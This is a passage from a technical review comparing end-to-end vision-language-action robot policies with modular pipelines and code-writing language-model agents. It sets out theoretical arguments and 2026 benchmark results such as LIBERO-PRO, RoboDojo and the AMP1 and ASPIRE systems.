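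The inequality applies to a VLA too, since its activations can't contain more about the cloth than the pixels do. The argument therefore also depends on the designer having left out something important and on training making the network keep it. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a robot-training simulator, supports the first premise, noting that images contain cues about space and shape that a short list of state values can't capture. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) raises a difficulty with the second. An end-to-end policy has to learn which features matter as well as how to act on them, which takes more data and testing. And if the softness isn't visible, the policy has to infer it from other evidence, such as how the cloth moved earlier, or act without knowing it.

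Discarding information can also help. A planner that receives only positions can't learn to depend on the colour of the table, because the colour doesn't affect the positions. An end-to-end policy can learn to depend on such details, which may be why π0.5 did much worse on Huang and colleagues' memory tasks when the scenes looked different.

In *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019) tested whether explicit descriptions of a scene help a learned policy. In simulations built from video games, they trained agents to drive through a city, ride a dirt bike along a trail and fight opponents in a labyrinth. Some agents received only the image, while others also received maps of depth, object types and motion. Both kinds of agent drove about equally well on the city streets used for training, but in new areas the agents with the extra inputs did better, even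 with about a tenth of the training experience.

The maps still helped when a small network predicted them from the same image. By the data processing inequality, all the information those maps held about the scene was already in the image, so the image-only agents had enough information but had not learned to use it in a way that worked elsewhere. This is limited evidence for pipelines, because no agent had to rely on the maps alone. The image-only agents also learned only from the task, whereas a VLA's backbone has already learned a good deal about objects from the web.

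### Errors that build up

If a pipeline has five stages and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole pipeline succeeds

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

or about 77 per cent of the time. With ten stages the figure is 60 per cent. A single network has no handoffs, so it seems to avoid the problem.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which they rarely are. Poor light, for example, can make both the detector and the program that estimates an object's angle fail. The pipeline succeeds 95 per cent of the time if all five stages fail in the same 5 per cent of scenes, and 75 per cent of the time if no two fail in the same scene, so independence is close to the worst case for these stage rates. The true figure can be lower still if engineers measured each stage on correct inputs, because a stage may do worse on the slightly wrong inputs it gets in practice.

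*PRISM* (2026) measured how perception errors affect a modular agent using the language model GPT-5.2 on 45 simulated tasks. With perfect perception, the agent completed 74 per cent of them. Hiding 20 per cent of objects at random lowered this to 72 per cent, and hiding 40 per cent lowered it to 64. If every task had depended on detecting one object once, hiding 20 per cent would have lowered it to about 59 per cent. When a vision-language model detected the objects, success fell to 62 per cent because the model's errors were systematic. A plausible explanation is that an agent often gets another chance to see an object it missed at random, but keeps missing one that its detector can't recognise.

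Retries further weaken the argument based on the 77 per cent figure. If each stage can retry once after a failure, and the second attempt is independent of the first, each stage's success rate rises from 95 to 99.75 per cent and the pipeline's from 77 to 98.8 per cent. This works only if the system detects the failure. In most of the simulated failures in *DeepInsight II*, the modules had reported success, so nothing would have triggered a retry.

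An end-to-end policy has its own compounding problem because it acts over many time steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this problem can be severe even in systems where the effect of a small push dies away by itself. They construct tasks in which the errors of any smooth, deterministic imitator grow exponentially with the number of steps, relative to its errors on the demonstrations. The demonstrations fit two possible systems that respond differently to commands and need different corrections, and a policy that imitates the expert well enough to stabilise one will destabilise the other. If errors grew by a hypothetical 10 per cent per step, a 1 mm error would reach about 12 cm after 50 steps, which is one second for π0.5.

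That proof doesn't cover most current VLAs, because they output chunks of actions and many generate them from random noise. In a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, a policy that generated its actions from noise drifted less than simple imitation, and using chunks reduced the drift further. They also prove that demonstrations with enough variation around the expert's path limit compounding errors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examined how many steps of a chunk a robot should execute before it plans again. Compounding errors strongly affected the best number of steps only with the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations.

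Removing the handoffs doesn't enable a policy to notice that it has dropped something, and VLAs still fail to recover from mistakes. For *HELM* (2026), two annotators labelled 83 failed OpenVLA episodes on LIBERO-Long. In 26 per cent of them, the policy made an error and then carried on from the disturbed scene, causing further errors. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that ACT and SmolVLA rarely recovered, although they had at least as many opportunities as other policies.

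In some tasks, though, the handoff between controllers is the weak point. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to catch a tumbling piece of space debris. Engineers usually divide this job among several controllers, with a hand-designed switch at the moment of contact, when the forces change abruptly. The single policy approached, gripped and steadied the object in 99.5 per cent of 1,000 simulated trials.

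It needed another kind of hand-designed structure, a formula that used the distance to the object to adjust both the rewards during training and how freely the arms could move. Without either adjustment, success fell to 54.6 per cent. The policy takes estimates of the object's position and motion, not camera images, so the experiment supports merging the phases of control but doesn't test merging perception with control. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues decline to rank their policy numerically against modular methods because those methods used different simulators and definitions of success.

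### Training for the task instead of a proxy

A module trained separately has its own goal, and it can get better at that goal without making the robot better at its task. Suppose a gripper's jaws open to 8 cm and must close around a long block 7 cm wide. The gripper can be off by only half a centimetre across the block's width, but by 3 cm along its length. One detector is always off by 1 cm across the width, and another by 2 cm along the length. The first detector scores better on a standard accuracy measure, but the robot can grasp the block only with the second.

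Joint training would choose correctly, because it scores the complete system. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the detector and the planner, L is the rate of failed grasps, and θ₁* and θ₂* are the weights that separate training produces, then

min L(θ₁, θ₂) ≤ L(θ₁*, θ₂*),

where the minimum is over all pairs of weights. The separately trained pair is one of those pairs, so the best pair can't be worse.

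That guarantee assumes that training finds the best pair and that L measures the task. Imitation learning usually violates the second assumption because it rewards a policy for matching the demonstrator's commands. A 1 cm error in open space is then penalized as much as a 1 cm error at the edge of the block. Matching commands is also a proxy, though a closer one than detection accuracy. Learning from success and failure, as π\*0.6 partly does, comes closer to the real goal.

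Even with the right objective, joint training doesn't always make better use of limited data. In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) compare methods for making business decisions, such as how much stock a shop should order. The two-step method fits a model of demand and then chooses the best order for that model. The integrated method adjusts the model to produce orders that would have been profitable in the past. The integrated method does better if no version of the model describes demand correctly, because it favours the errors that reduce profit least. If some version is correct and there are enough data, the two-step method does better, because it estimates the model more efficiently.

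The proofs don't cover robots, but they suggest when a pipeline should do well. The position and orientation of a rigid mug are nearly all the information a robot needs to grasp it, so a pipeline that estimates them first should do well. Any short list of numbers describing a crumpled cloth is wrong in some way, so joint training has more room to improve performance.

Joint training can also fail to find a good solution. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) acknowledges that joint training makes every learning step serve the final goal, but argues that it ignores what the designers know about how to divide the problem. In one experiment, each module in a chain only had to copy one of ten symbols through a narrow layer of four units. A single module learned this easily, but each extra module multiplied the training effort by about ten. With five modules, eight of ten runs had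 not succeeded after a billion updates. When all the modules still perform poorly, none gets a useful signal about how to improve.

In another experiment, closer to robotics, a simulated robot had to plan five moves on a small grid, using one module to predict the effects of moves and another to choose them. Joint training succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the others, the robot only turned on the spot, which avoided penalties. Training either module by itself worked every time. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) reports a similar gap on other simple problems. It attributes the gap to gradients, the signals used to adjust a network's weights, being noisier and less informative in end-to-end training.

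Glasmachers calls these examples "somewhat contrived", and later networks with billions of weights have trained well end to end. But VLAs usually combine a pretrained backbone with an untrained action expert, which brings back a milder form of the problem. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that gradients from the untrained expert damaged the backbone's ability to follow language. For example, when told to put a spoon in a bin, π0 picked up a piece of trash instead.

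Freezing the backbone protected its knowledge, but then the policy never succeeded. Driess and colleagues instead trained the backbone on robot movements written as tokens and blocked the action expert's gradients from reaching the backbone. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists this as a refinement that applies across several types of VLA. So the backbone needs to learn from the robot's task, as the argument for joint training implies, but sending every error signal through the whole network made the policy worse.

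Engineers can train two modules jointly and still keep a position as the interface between them, using errors in the final movement to adjust both. The risk is that the number passed between the modules stops representing the position, because training will produce wrong positions if they lead to better grasps. As Glasmachers points out, nothing in joint training forces a module to perform its intended role.

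### How much data joint training needs

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), who both worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argue in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that an end-to-end system can need exponentially more examples than a modular one. To test whether a system fails with probability ε or 2ε, engineers have to see some failures, which takes on the order of 1/ε examples. If a car must fail no more than once in a billion situations, testing alone takes about a billion examples, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training to take several orders of magnitude more.

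A modular system can get by with fewer if an accident requires several things to go wrong together. For example, a car might hit another vehicle only if its camera system misses the vehicle, its radar system misses it too, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. If these T conditions have probabilities p₁ to p_T, and are roughly independent, then

P(accident) ≤ cᵀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T,

where c measures how much more likely each condition becomes once the others hold. With three one-in-a-million conditions and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, about 23 million examples without a single instance of any condition would establish all three rates with 99 per cent confidence. Testing the whole system directly would take on the order of 10¹⁸ examples.

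This argument also multiplies probabilities, but it applies to systems that fail only when every safeguard fails, whereas one failed stage is enough to ruin the task in the five-stage pipeline. A robot arm that locates a bowl, plans a grasp and then closes its gripper has no such redundancy, so the bound doesn't help it. The assumption about c is also fragile, because if the radar fails whenever the camera does, c is about a million and the second safeguard adds nothing. A household robot that is allowed to fail once in 20 attempts needs perhaps a few hundred test runs, which is feasible for either design.

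More recent theoretical results are mixed. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies models that apply the same learned function repeatedly, as language models do. The number of training examples they need doesn't depend on the number of steps if the data include the intermediate steps, but can grow in proportion to it if the data include only the final answers. However, *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs cases in which the steps are hard to learn and the final answer is trivial. Labelling the steps also costs money, and as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge, an end-to-end system doesn't need those labels.

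### Methods that improve with scale

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first built in their own understanding of the problem, which helped for a while, but general methods that could use much more computation eventually did better. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with computation, and advises against building in simple ideas about space and objects. An interface that lists objects and their positions builds in such ideas.

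Lee compares RT-2 to GPT-3, the language model whose size let it do many tasks without special training. RT-2 had billions of parameters to RT-1's 35 million, and it coped much better with unfamiliar objects and rooms. But RT-2 had also learned from web data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from its size.

In his 2026 essay *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts that robotics will follow the same course as language models, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards. He says the main obstacle is a lack of data. Language models could be trained on the web, where almost every new page added something, but robotics has no such supply and is "science rich and data poor". He therefore thinks imitation followed by fine-tuning will not be enough, and expects the winning method to build simulations of real places, train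 robots in them by trial and error, and transfer the results to the real world.

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model, whereas the largest reported set of remotely operated robot demonstrations covered about one year. He argues that simulation is a poor substitute for handling real objects because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. He accepts that end-to-end models will probably win eventually. Until then, he recommends deploying robots that combine learning with conventional modules and collecting data from them as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by using such robots to sort packages.

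The 100,000-year figure describes the size of the data gap better than the time needed to close it. It assumes that robots need as much data of their own as a chatbot and that collection never speeds up, but much of a VLA's knowledge comes from the web. GR00T N1.7 already draws on more than two years' worth of human video, although that video contains no robot commands. More data may also bring diminishing returns. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* cites studies in which more demonstrations steadily improved predictions on recorded drives, but the gains levelled off when the software controlled the car.

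A more fundamental objection is that scale also helps program-writing agents. Their language models come from the same growth in data and computation, and their detectors can improve with scale too. Sutton recommends learning and search, and neither requires a single network from camera to motor. His warning about built-in concepts does apply to the functions such an agent calls, because people still define them, but the model generates the code that combines them. The model can also use the vast supply of existing code, while a VLA needs scarce recordings of robot movements to learn how to act.

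### What the arguments predict

Each argument implies a different pattern of results. To test one fairly, researchers have to keep the other factors constant. If they compare a large new VLA with an old pipeline built around a small detector, the VLA could perform better because of scale alone.

| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | End-to-end policies lead most with cloth, liquids and other things that are hard to describe in a few numbers, and adding the missing quantity to the interface narrows the gap | They lead just as much with rigid objects in known positions |
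| Compounding | Pipelines fall further behind as the number of handoffs grows, and retries narrow the gap | End-to-end policies lose as much on long tasks, or more |
| Objective | Training the same modules jointly, on the same data, raises task success even if detection accuracy falls | Separate training does as well or better |
| Scale | End-to-end policies improve faster than the alternatives as data and computation grow | Program-writing agents improve as fast when their language models do |

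## How end-to-end policies compare with programs and agents in tests

### When modular systems led

On household instruction tasks, modular systems had the best early results. Min and colleagues' modular system, FILM, completed only about a quarter of ALFRED's simulated chores in unfamiliar rooms, but unlike most end-to-end models of the time, it didn't need recordings of an expert doing the tasks. Adding step-by-step instructions raised its score from 24.46 to 26.49 per cent. Some of FILM's advantage came from its hand-written task templates, which took less than 20 minutes to write and work because ALFRED's instructions follow regular patterns.

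*Modular Networks for Compositional Instruction Following* (2020) offers a better test of modularity itself, because its modules, which each handled one type of step, were all learned and had the same architecture. On ALFRED, this model did better at individual steps than a single network did, both in new rooms and in new combinations of tasks.

Tests of robot navigation gave similar results. According to the thesis *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents* (2021), classical planners with a depth sensor beat end-to-end policies on some long-distance tasks, and systems that kept the classical structure but learned each module beat both. Those systems also did about as well on a real robot as in simulation. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022) compared the three approaches and found that an end-to-end navigator's success rate lost most of its value when it moved from simulation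 to real robots. One likely reason is that simulated images differ from real ones. An end-to-end policy acts directly on the unfamiliar pixels, while a planner that works from a map is affected only if the detector puts the wrong things on the map.

Those navigators learned to act in simulation. VLAs also learn from web data and real robots, so their results could be quite different.

### The systems in the 2026 tests

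By 2026, the main alternative to a VLA was a language model that writes code. Some systems write and debug the code before the test, then run it without the language model. *RHO* describes a coding agent that repeatedly edits a folder of Python files, tries each version in a simulator, and keeps any that does best on at least one practice layout. RAX, the system in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), explores practice scenes, tries out its program, and then submits it for testing.

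Other agents keep the language model in control while the robot works. In one episode from *HexaShell* (2026), a two-armed robot had to press three buttons in a certain order. The model wrote five short pieces of code. The first measured the buttons' positions from a camera image, and the others moved an arm to those coordinates, pressed the buttons, and returned the arm to its home position. After most steps, the model looked at a new image. An engineer could compare every coordinate in that code with the real position of a button.

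Hybrid systems give the agent a VLA as one of the functions it can call.

*When the World Is the Test Suite*, a November 2026 survey by Li and colleagues, collects comparisons of end-to-end policies with programs and agents. Some of the clearest come from *Towards Generalizable Vision-Language Robotic Manipulation*, by Garcia, Chen and Schmid (2024). They built GemBench, a simulated benchmark with 16 training tasks, and tested their own end-to-end policy, 3D-LOTUS, against a modular version, 3D-LOTUS++. In the modular version, a language model plans the steps, a separate model finds the objects, and a modified 3D-LOTUS moves the arm. Other figures come from *ASPIRE*, by Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), which describes an agent that repairs its own programs, and from RoboDojo, a benchmark for simulated two-armed robots.

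| Test | End-to-end policy | Program or modular system |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, GemBench | 94.3% (3D-LOTUS) | 68.7% (3D-LOTUS++) |
| Familiar tasks, LIBERO | 98.8% (best of nine policies) | 98.5% (RAX) |
| Long tasks, GemBench | 0.3% (3D-LOTUS) | 17.4% (3D-LOTUS++) |
| Long tasks with changes, LIBERO-PRO | 5% (π0.5) | 30.5% (ASPIRE) |
| Long tasks, RoboDojo | 37.0% (VPP2, a world-action model) | 31.5% (early HexaShell) |
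| New positions, LIBERO-PRO | 42.3% (best reported) | 76.0% (RAX) |
| New goals, LIBERO-PRO | 11.2–60.6% (π0.5, by task set) | 67% (ASPIRE) |

### Familiar tasks and long tasks

The first GemBench row keeps the training tasks and mainly changes where the objects are. The end-to-end policy had nearly mastered these tasks, while the modular version could also fail at planning or at finding objects, which may explain much of the 26-point gap. Garcia and her colleagues also changed how the motion policy takes in the scene, predicts its path and decides when to stop, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modularity.

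On LIBERO, the best of the nine policies beat RAX by only 0.3 points, although the policies had learned from 50 demonstrations per task and RAX from none. Both scores are so close to 100 per cent that LIBERO is now of little use for comparing the two approaches. Programs caught up only recently. In an older comparison that Li and colleagues cite, on eight LIBERO tasks, a fine-tuned OpenVLA succeeded in 65.0 per cent of episodes, a model trained to write robot code in 52.4 per cent, and Code as Policies in 14.8 per cent.

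3D-LOTUS almost never completed GemBench's long tasks. Its modular version did better but still failed in more than 80 per cent of attempts. On LIBERO-PRO's long tasks, ASPIRE scored 30.5 per cent without practising them, using a library of repairs it had collected on 90 other tasks. With an empty library it scored 4.7 per cent, about the same as π0.5. Most of ASPIRE's gain on these tasks therefore came from the library rather than from writing code.

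The end-to-end policies did better on RoboDojo's long tasks, but they had trained on demonstrations from that benchmark. Together, these results suggest that a policy can handle a long task it has trained on but fails when the task is both long and new.

### New positions and new goals

Programs have their largest leads on LIBERO-PRO. On six combinations of task set and change, *RHO* reports success in 45.0 per cent of 3,000 trials, compared with 12.83 per cent for π0.5. CaP-Agent0, an agent that writes new code in every trial, scored 18.17 per cent.

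The figure for π0.5 is too low because it includes tests in which LIBERO-PRO's released code gave policies the old instruction. The corrected results of Chen, Hou and colleagues for π0.5 average about 31 per cent over the same six combinations, which cuts RHO's lead from 32 points to about 14.

The choice of π0.5 checkpoint matters even more. *Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one trained on 130 LIBERO tasks instead of the usual 40. It averages about 56 per cent on those six combinations, more than RHO. The wider training may have included some of the "new" goals and layouts, so this policy may have had less to generalise. Still, a researcher could conclude that RHO beats π0.5 or loses to it, depending on the checkpoint they used.

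The best programs score higher than either. With Claude Opus 4.6 as its language model, ASPIRE reached 77 per cent on new positions and 67 per cent on new goals. CaP-Agent0 reached only 16 per cent on new goals, whereas a correctly instructed π0.5 averaged about 28 per cent on the same three task sets in the tests by Chen, Hou and colleagues. So only some systems that write code, especially those that practise beforehand, have this lead.

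### Tasks with difficult contact

A program that receives only positions in metres can't measure how hard the gripper is pushing. Li and colleagues report several failures of this kind. Gemini Robotics-ER, a model that wrote code for a real two-armed robot without practice, failed every time it tried to fold a dress. In one set of simulated drawer tests, the end-to-end policy RT-1-X succeeded 59.7 per cent of the time, compared with 40.3 per cent for a modular pipeline.

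Force measurements can make a large difference to a robot's success rate. In an experiment called FORCA, the same language model wrote programs for a real UR5e arm with and without force data. With force data, the arm opened a drawer and turned a door handle in all ten trials of each task. Without it, the arm opened the drawer in four trials and turned the handle in one.

A better language model can also help. Lu and colleagues had ASPIRE fit a nut over a peg in simulation. It succeeded in 9 per cent of trials with Opus 4.6 and in every trial with Opus 5.5, using the same robot functions and test layouts, so the lower rate was not a fixed limit of controlling the robot with code. They report no result for an end-to-end policy on that task, so the experiment doesn't show that programs now outperform such policies on tasks that involve contact.

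### How ASPIRE repairs a program

ASPIRE nearly automates what an engineer does with a pipeline's log. A coding agent writes a program that calls functions for perception, planning and control. For each call, the software records the inputs, the outputs, whether the call succeeded, and camera images from just before and after it.

In one simulated household task, the robot had to drive to a table and pick up a radio, but it repeatedly failed to approach the radio. In the record, the detector had returned the radio's position, but the navigation calls had returned planning errors. The agent checked the navigation targets and found that they were within about 20 cm of the table's edge, where the planner rejected them because of the collision risk. It therefore wrote a routine that tries approaching from other angles, without changing the detector or the grasp. The robot then picked up the radio.

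After a repair works on the practice layouts, the agent writes a short note on the failure and the fix. A second agent tries the task with that note, and the fix enters a shared library only if it works again. ASPIRE can also write several programs for a task, run them all, and use the best ones and their remaining failures to write the next batch. Jena and colleagues count ASPIRE among the very few systems that combine feedback, memory and this kind of search.

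Lu and colleagues tested the system on LIBERO-PRO with parts removed to see how much each contributed. The basic version succeeded in 14 per cent of trials. Adding the software that records calls and retests repairs raised this to 62 per cent, and searching over several programs raised it to 72 per cent.

The 48-point jump is strong evidence that debugging helps, but it doesn't show how much the readable records contribute. The basic version had neither the records nor the chance to test repairs, and Li and colleagues say the library was added at the same stage. To separate these effects, researchers would have to let an agent retry as often as ASPIRE does while telling it only whether the robot succeeded.

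The loop also needs a capable language model. On one LIBERO-PRO set, success ranged from 15 per cent with GPT-6 Luna to 99 per cent with Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. With Sonnet 5.5, developing a program cost about $12 per task. ASPIRE can use only the robot functions that people have given it, so it may still fail at tasks that need a kind of sensing or control those functions don't provide.

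### AMP1 on a real arm

The largest lead for an agent on a physical robot comes from researchers at Apple, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*. Their system, AMP1, keeps a language model in control throughout the episode. The model writes code that reads the cameras and specifies the gripper's path, but it has no ready-made functions for grasping or placing. They tested it with Claude Opus 5.5 on a Franka arm, against π0.5 and a world-action model called FLUX 3 Action. Each system had nine attempts at each of 12 tasks, including these:

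| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | AMP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cube and the banana in the bowl | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Pour the blue cubes onto the plate | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Put all the tools except the hammer in the right bin | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Push four cubes into a straight row with a spatula | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| All 12 tasks (108 attempts) | 30 | 49 | 104 |

One difference in the rules helped AMP1. When an arm hits something, its controller may stop the motion and report an error. AMP1 could clear the error and continue, but for π0.5 and FLUX the error ended the attempt. Without this advantage, AMP1 succeeded in 94 of 108 attempts, so this difference explains only a small part of its lead.

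The researchers chose the tasks themselves, and many require the robot to leave something out, remember something or prepare an object before grasping it. All three systems succeeded every time at putting the cube and the banana in the bowl. In the bowl-and-plate task, the bowl started upside down on a bin, where the gripper couldn't grasp it. In one attempt, AMP1 slid the plate against the bin and pushed the bowl off the bin's edge onto the plate. π0.5 and FLUX often kept attempting an impossible grasp. The results therefore show a large advantage for AMP1 on tasks that need some problem-solving, but are weaker evidence about routine picking and placing.

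AMP1 also led on RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks. It succeeded in 85.6 per cent of episodes with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 49.2 per cent for the best VLA. With vague instructions it scored 84.0 per cent, while π0.5 fell from 28.0 to 15.2 per cent. AMP1 normally had depth measurements and camera calibration, which most VLAs don't use. But when Bagherieh and colleagues gave it only ordinary colour images, it reached 75.8 per cent with Opus 5.5.

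The language model made more difference than the sensors. AMP1 scored 82.8 per cent with Opus 5.5 but 35.2 per cent with the older Opus 4.5, below the best VLA's score.

In another experiment, the researchers gave AMP1 extra functions that plan and carry out a whole grasp or placement. The six weakest language models did better with these functions, by up to 17.6 percentage points, but the four strongest did worse, by up to 7.5. Bagherieh and colleagues explain that a grasping function retries internally and then returns only whether it succeeded. With direct control, the model receives the result of each movement and can correct a mistake immediately. For the strongest models, less visible steps came with worse performance, although the functions were also imperfect, which may explain part of the loss.

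### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

RoboDojo gives a more mixed picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested GPT-6 Astra on all 42 tasks, with 50 episodes each. At every turn, Astra looked at three camera images and chose a position and angle for one or both grippers. Ordinary software turned that choice into joint movements. Astra had no robot-specific training, yet its average success rate of 22.48 per cent was higher than that of any of the 40 policies on the public leaderboard. The table compares it with two of the best, in per cent:

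| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | G0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.50 | 10.95 | 12.83 |
| Precision | 4.00 | 16.75 | 20.42 |
| Long tasks | 8.25 | 19.50 | 32.25 |
| Memory | 38.67 | 47.44 | 7.33 |
| Open-ended | 31.00 | 2.08 | 1.58 |
| Average | 22.48 | 19.34 | 14.88 |

The averages don't show that the systems succeed at different tasks. Astra aligned blocks in half of its attempts, while no policy on the leaderboard reached 5 per cent. But G0.5 succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at a mahjong task that Astra never completed. Astra identified the right tile in one of its attempts, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all of its failures there.

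Astra leads DM0.5 by only about three points, and the comparison wasn't quite equal. Astra, unlike the policies, received a description of each task and its scoring stages, which Zhang and colleagues had adapted from the benchmark's wiki. The result is also weak evidence about language models in general, because GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.88 per cent with the same software and descriptions.

Researchers soon got much better results from the same model. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports 26.92 per cent for Astra under direct control. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), Astra wrote code instead of issuing one movement at a time. Its success rate rose from 56 to 98 per cent at sorting objects and from 40 to 100 per cent at stacking blocks according to an instruction, but only from 4 to 34 per cent at picking objects off a moving conveyor belt, where timing matters.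 Li and colleagues report 57.74 per cent across all tasks for Auriga, another system that uses Astra, under the official leaderboard's protocol.

Practice also improves an agent's results. Bagherieh and colleagues gave AMP1 a folder in which Opus 5.5 could save notes and code, and let it practise each RoboDojo task for up to 48 episodes. Its success rate on new layouts rose from 26.4 to 84.1 per cent, compared with 68.9 per cent for the best leaderboard entry in early November. They ran the practice five times per task and tested the most successful run, which somewhat inflates the result. On the mahjong task, the agent compared a successful practice episode with a failed one and worked out that the tile had to be the right way up. It saved that rule as a note, which a person can read and correct.

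### A planner around a frozen policy

*Harness VLA* best isolates the value of a readable planner because it compares the same VLA with and without one. Zhang and colleagues left a π0.5 checkpoint unchanged and had a language model decide when to call it. Ordinary motion functions bring the gripper near the target, and π0.5 takes over for the grasp or another step that involves contact. The language model then checks the result and, if the gripper has missed, moves the arm back into position and calls π0.5 again.

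On LIBERO-PRO, the planner raised the success rate from 50.0 to 82.4 per cent. It made almost no difference on the original LIBERO tasks, succeeding in 384 of 400 episodes (96.0 per cent), compared with 381 (95.3 per cent) for π0.5 alone. Another VLA, AtomVLA, did slightly better than both, at 97.0 per cent. On a benchmark of household kitchen tasks, the best version of the planner raised a different VLA's success rate from 30.0 to 57.2 per cent.

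Part of the gain came from practice rather than from understanding the instruction. Before the LIBERO-PRO tests, the planner had practised each task on one layout and stored a sequence of calls that worked. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on LIBERO-Goal without these stored sequences, success fell from 87 to 79 per cent with changed goals and from 87 to 31 per cent with moved objects, below the 42 per cent that π0.5 achieved alone. The planner could work out a new goal immediately, but it needed practice to learn how to use π0.5 when objects had moved.

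Other tests support combining the two approaches. In one that Li and colleagues describe, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 40 of 60 episodes when it wrote its own code, and a VLA succeeded in 32. The model's code succeeded in 51 when the VLA did the grasping. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra reviewed movements that π0.5 proposed and could correct them, but about 86 per cent of the control steps still followed π0.5.

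A planner doesn't always help this much. On a set of long tasks that depend on memory, Harness VLA scored 23.1 per cent and π0.5 alone scored 21.5 per cent. Another hybrid, BATON, scored 63.5 per cent with the same VLA and language model as Harness VLA. BATON checks that the robot is ready before each call to the VLA, and restores the scene if the previous step has disturbed it. This suggests that checking the robot and the scene between steps can matter as much as having a planner.

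### Speed

End-to-end policies are much faster than agents that call a language model during the task. AMP1 took about three minutes on average to put the cube and the banana in the bowl, while π0.5 took 26 seconds. AMP1's arm moved for only 44 seconds of those three minutes and spent the rest waiting for the language model. CaP-X, the system behind CaP-Agent0, is slower still, with a median of 14 minutes per LIBERO-PRO episode.

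Simulated benchmarks often don't show this delay, because the simulator can pause until the model responds. In the real world, a glass sliding off a table keeps moving while the model computes. Bagherieh and colleagues acknowledge that AMP1 can't revise a movement once it has started, and that their tests mostly involved stationary objects.

The delay comes from calling the language model, not from running readable code. On one RoboDojo task, RAX's agent spent 17 minutes generating actions in its first successful episode, while its finished program needed about six seconds. Li and colleagues also describe programs that ran on two real arms without a language model. These programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, which took about one to two minutes each.

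Developing such a program can take a long time. On another real robot station, agents took about an hour and a half to first succeed at a block-storage task and 45 hours to first succeed at pushing a T-shaped block into place. They could not produce a working program for plugging in an Ethernet cable, even after 240 hours. Training a VLA also takes time, but much of the work goes into recording demonstrations.

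### How fair the comparisons are

Many of the programs had more practice than the policies they beat. Before each LIBERO-PRO test, ASPIRE could debug its program on 15 layouts with changed positions or goals, while the standard π0.5 had been trained only on the original tasks. Lu and colleagues used different layouts for the final test, so ASPIRE couldn't simply memorise them, but it had already practised on the kind of change that was meant to be unfamiliar.

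The policies had an advantage too, since many learned from 50 human demonstrations per task, which ASPIRE, RHO and RAX did without. Some programs also succeeded without practising the changed tasks. RHO practised only on the original LIBERO tasks, and AMP1 had no practice on RoboLab-120 or the real arm. A fairer test would give a program and a policy the same time or money to prepare for the changed tasks, and let each use it in its own way. In Chen, Hou and colleagues' test on a real arm, varied demonstrations helped a policy cope with new positions, so they might close much of the gap.

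Researchers have also mostly used tests that suit programs. LIBERO-PRO makes five kinds of change, but the direct comparisons that Li and colleagues found cover only two of these, positions and goals. VLAs cope fairly well with changes in appearance. A program might do worse if its detector didn't recognise a bowl in a new colour, but nobody has compared the two on appearance alone.

Li and colleagues suggest that programs and policies may generalise in different ways. A program's explicit steps make it easier to change the goal or the order of actions, while a policy may cope better with small variations in how things look and move. This explanation would fit most of the results, but it remains a hypothesis until researchers compare the same systems on every kind of change.

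### Which predictions held

If end-to-end policies win because interfaces leave out information, they should lead most on tasks that are hard to describe in a few numbers. Some results fit this explanation. The best policies on RoboDojo poured balls into a vase and liquid into a cup in over 40 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 per cent for Astra, and force data helped programs open drawers and turn handles. But blocks are easy to describe, and one policy built a tower of them in 78.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 2 per cent for Astra. In one failure, Astra knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. Missing information about the objects does not explain this well, because the cameras showed where the tower was.

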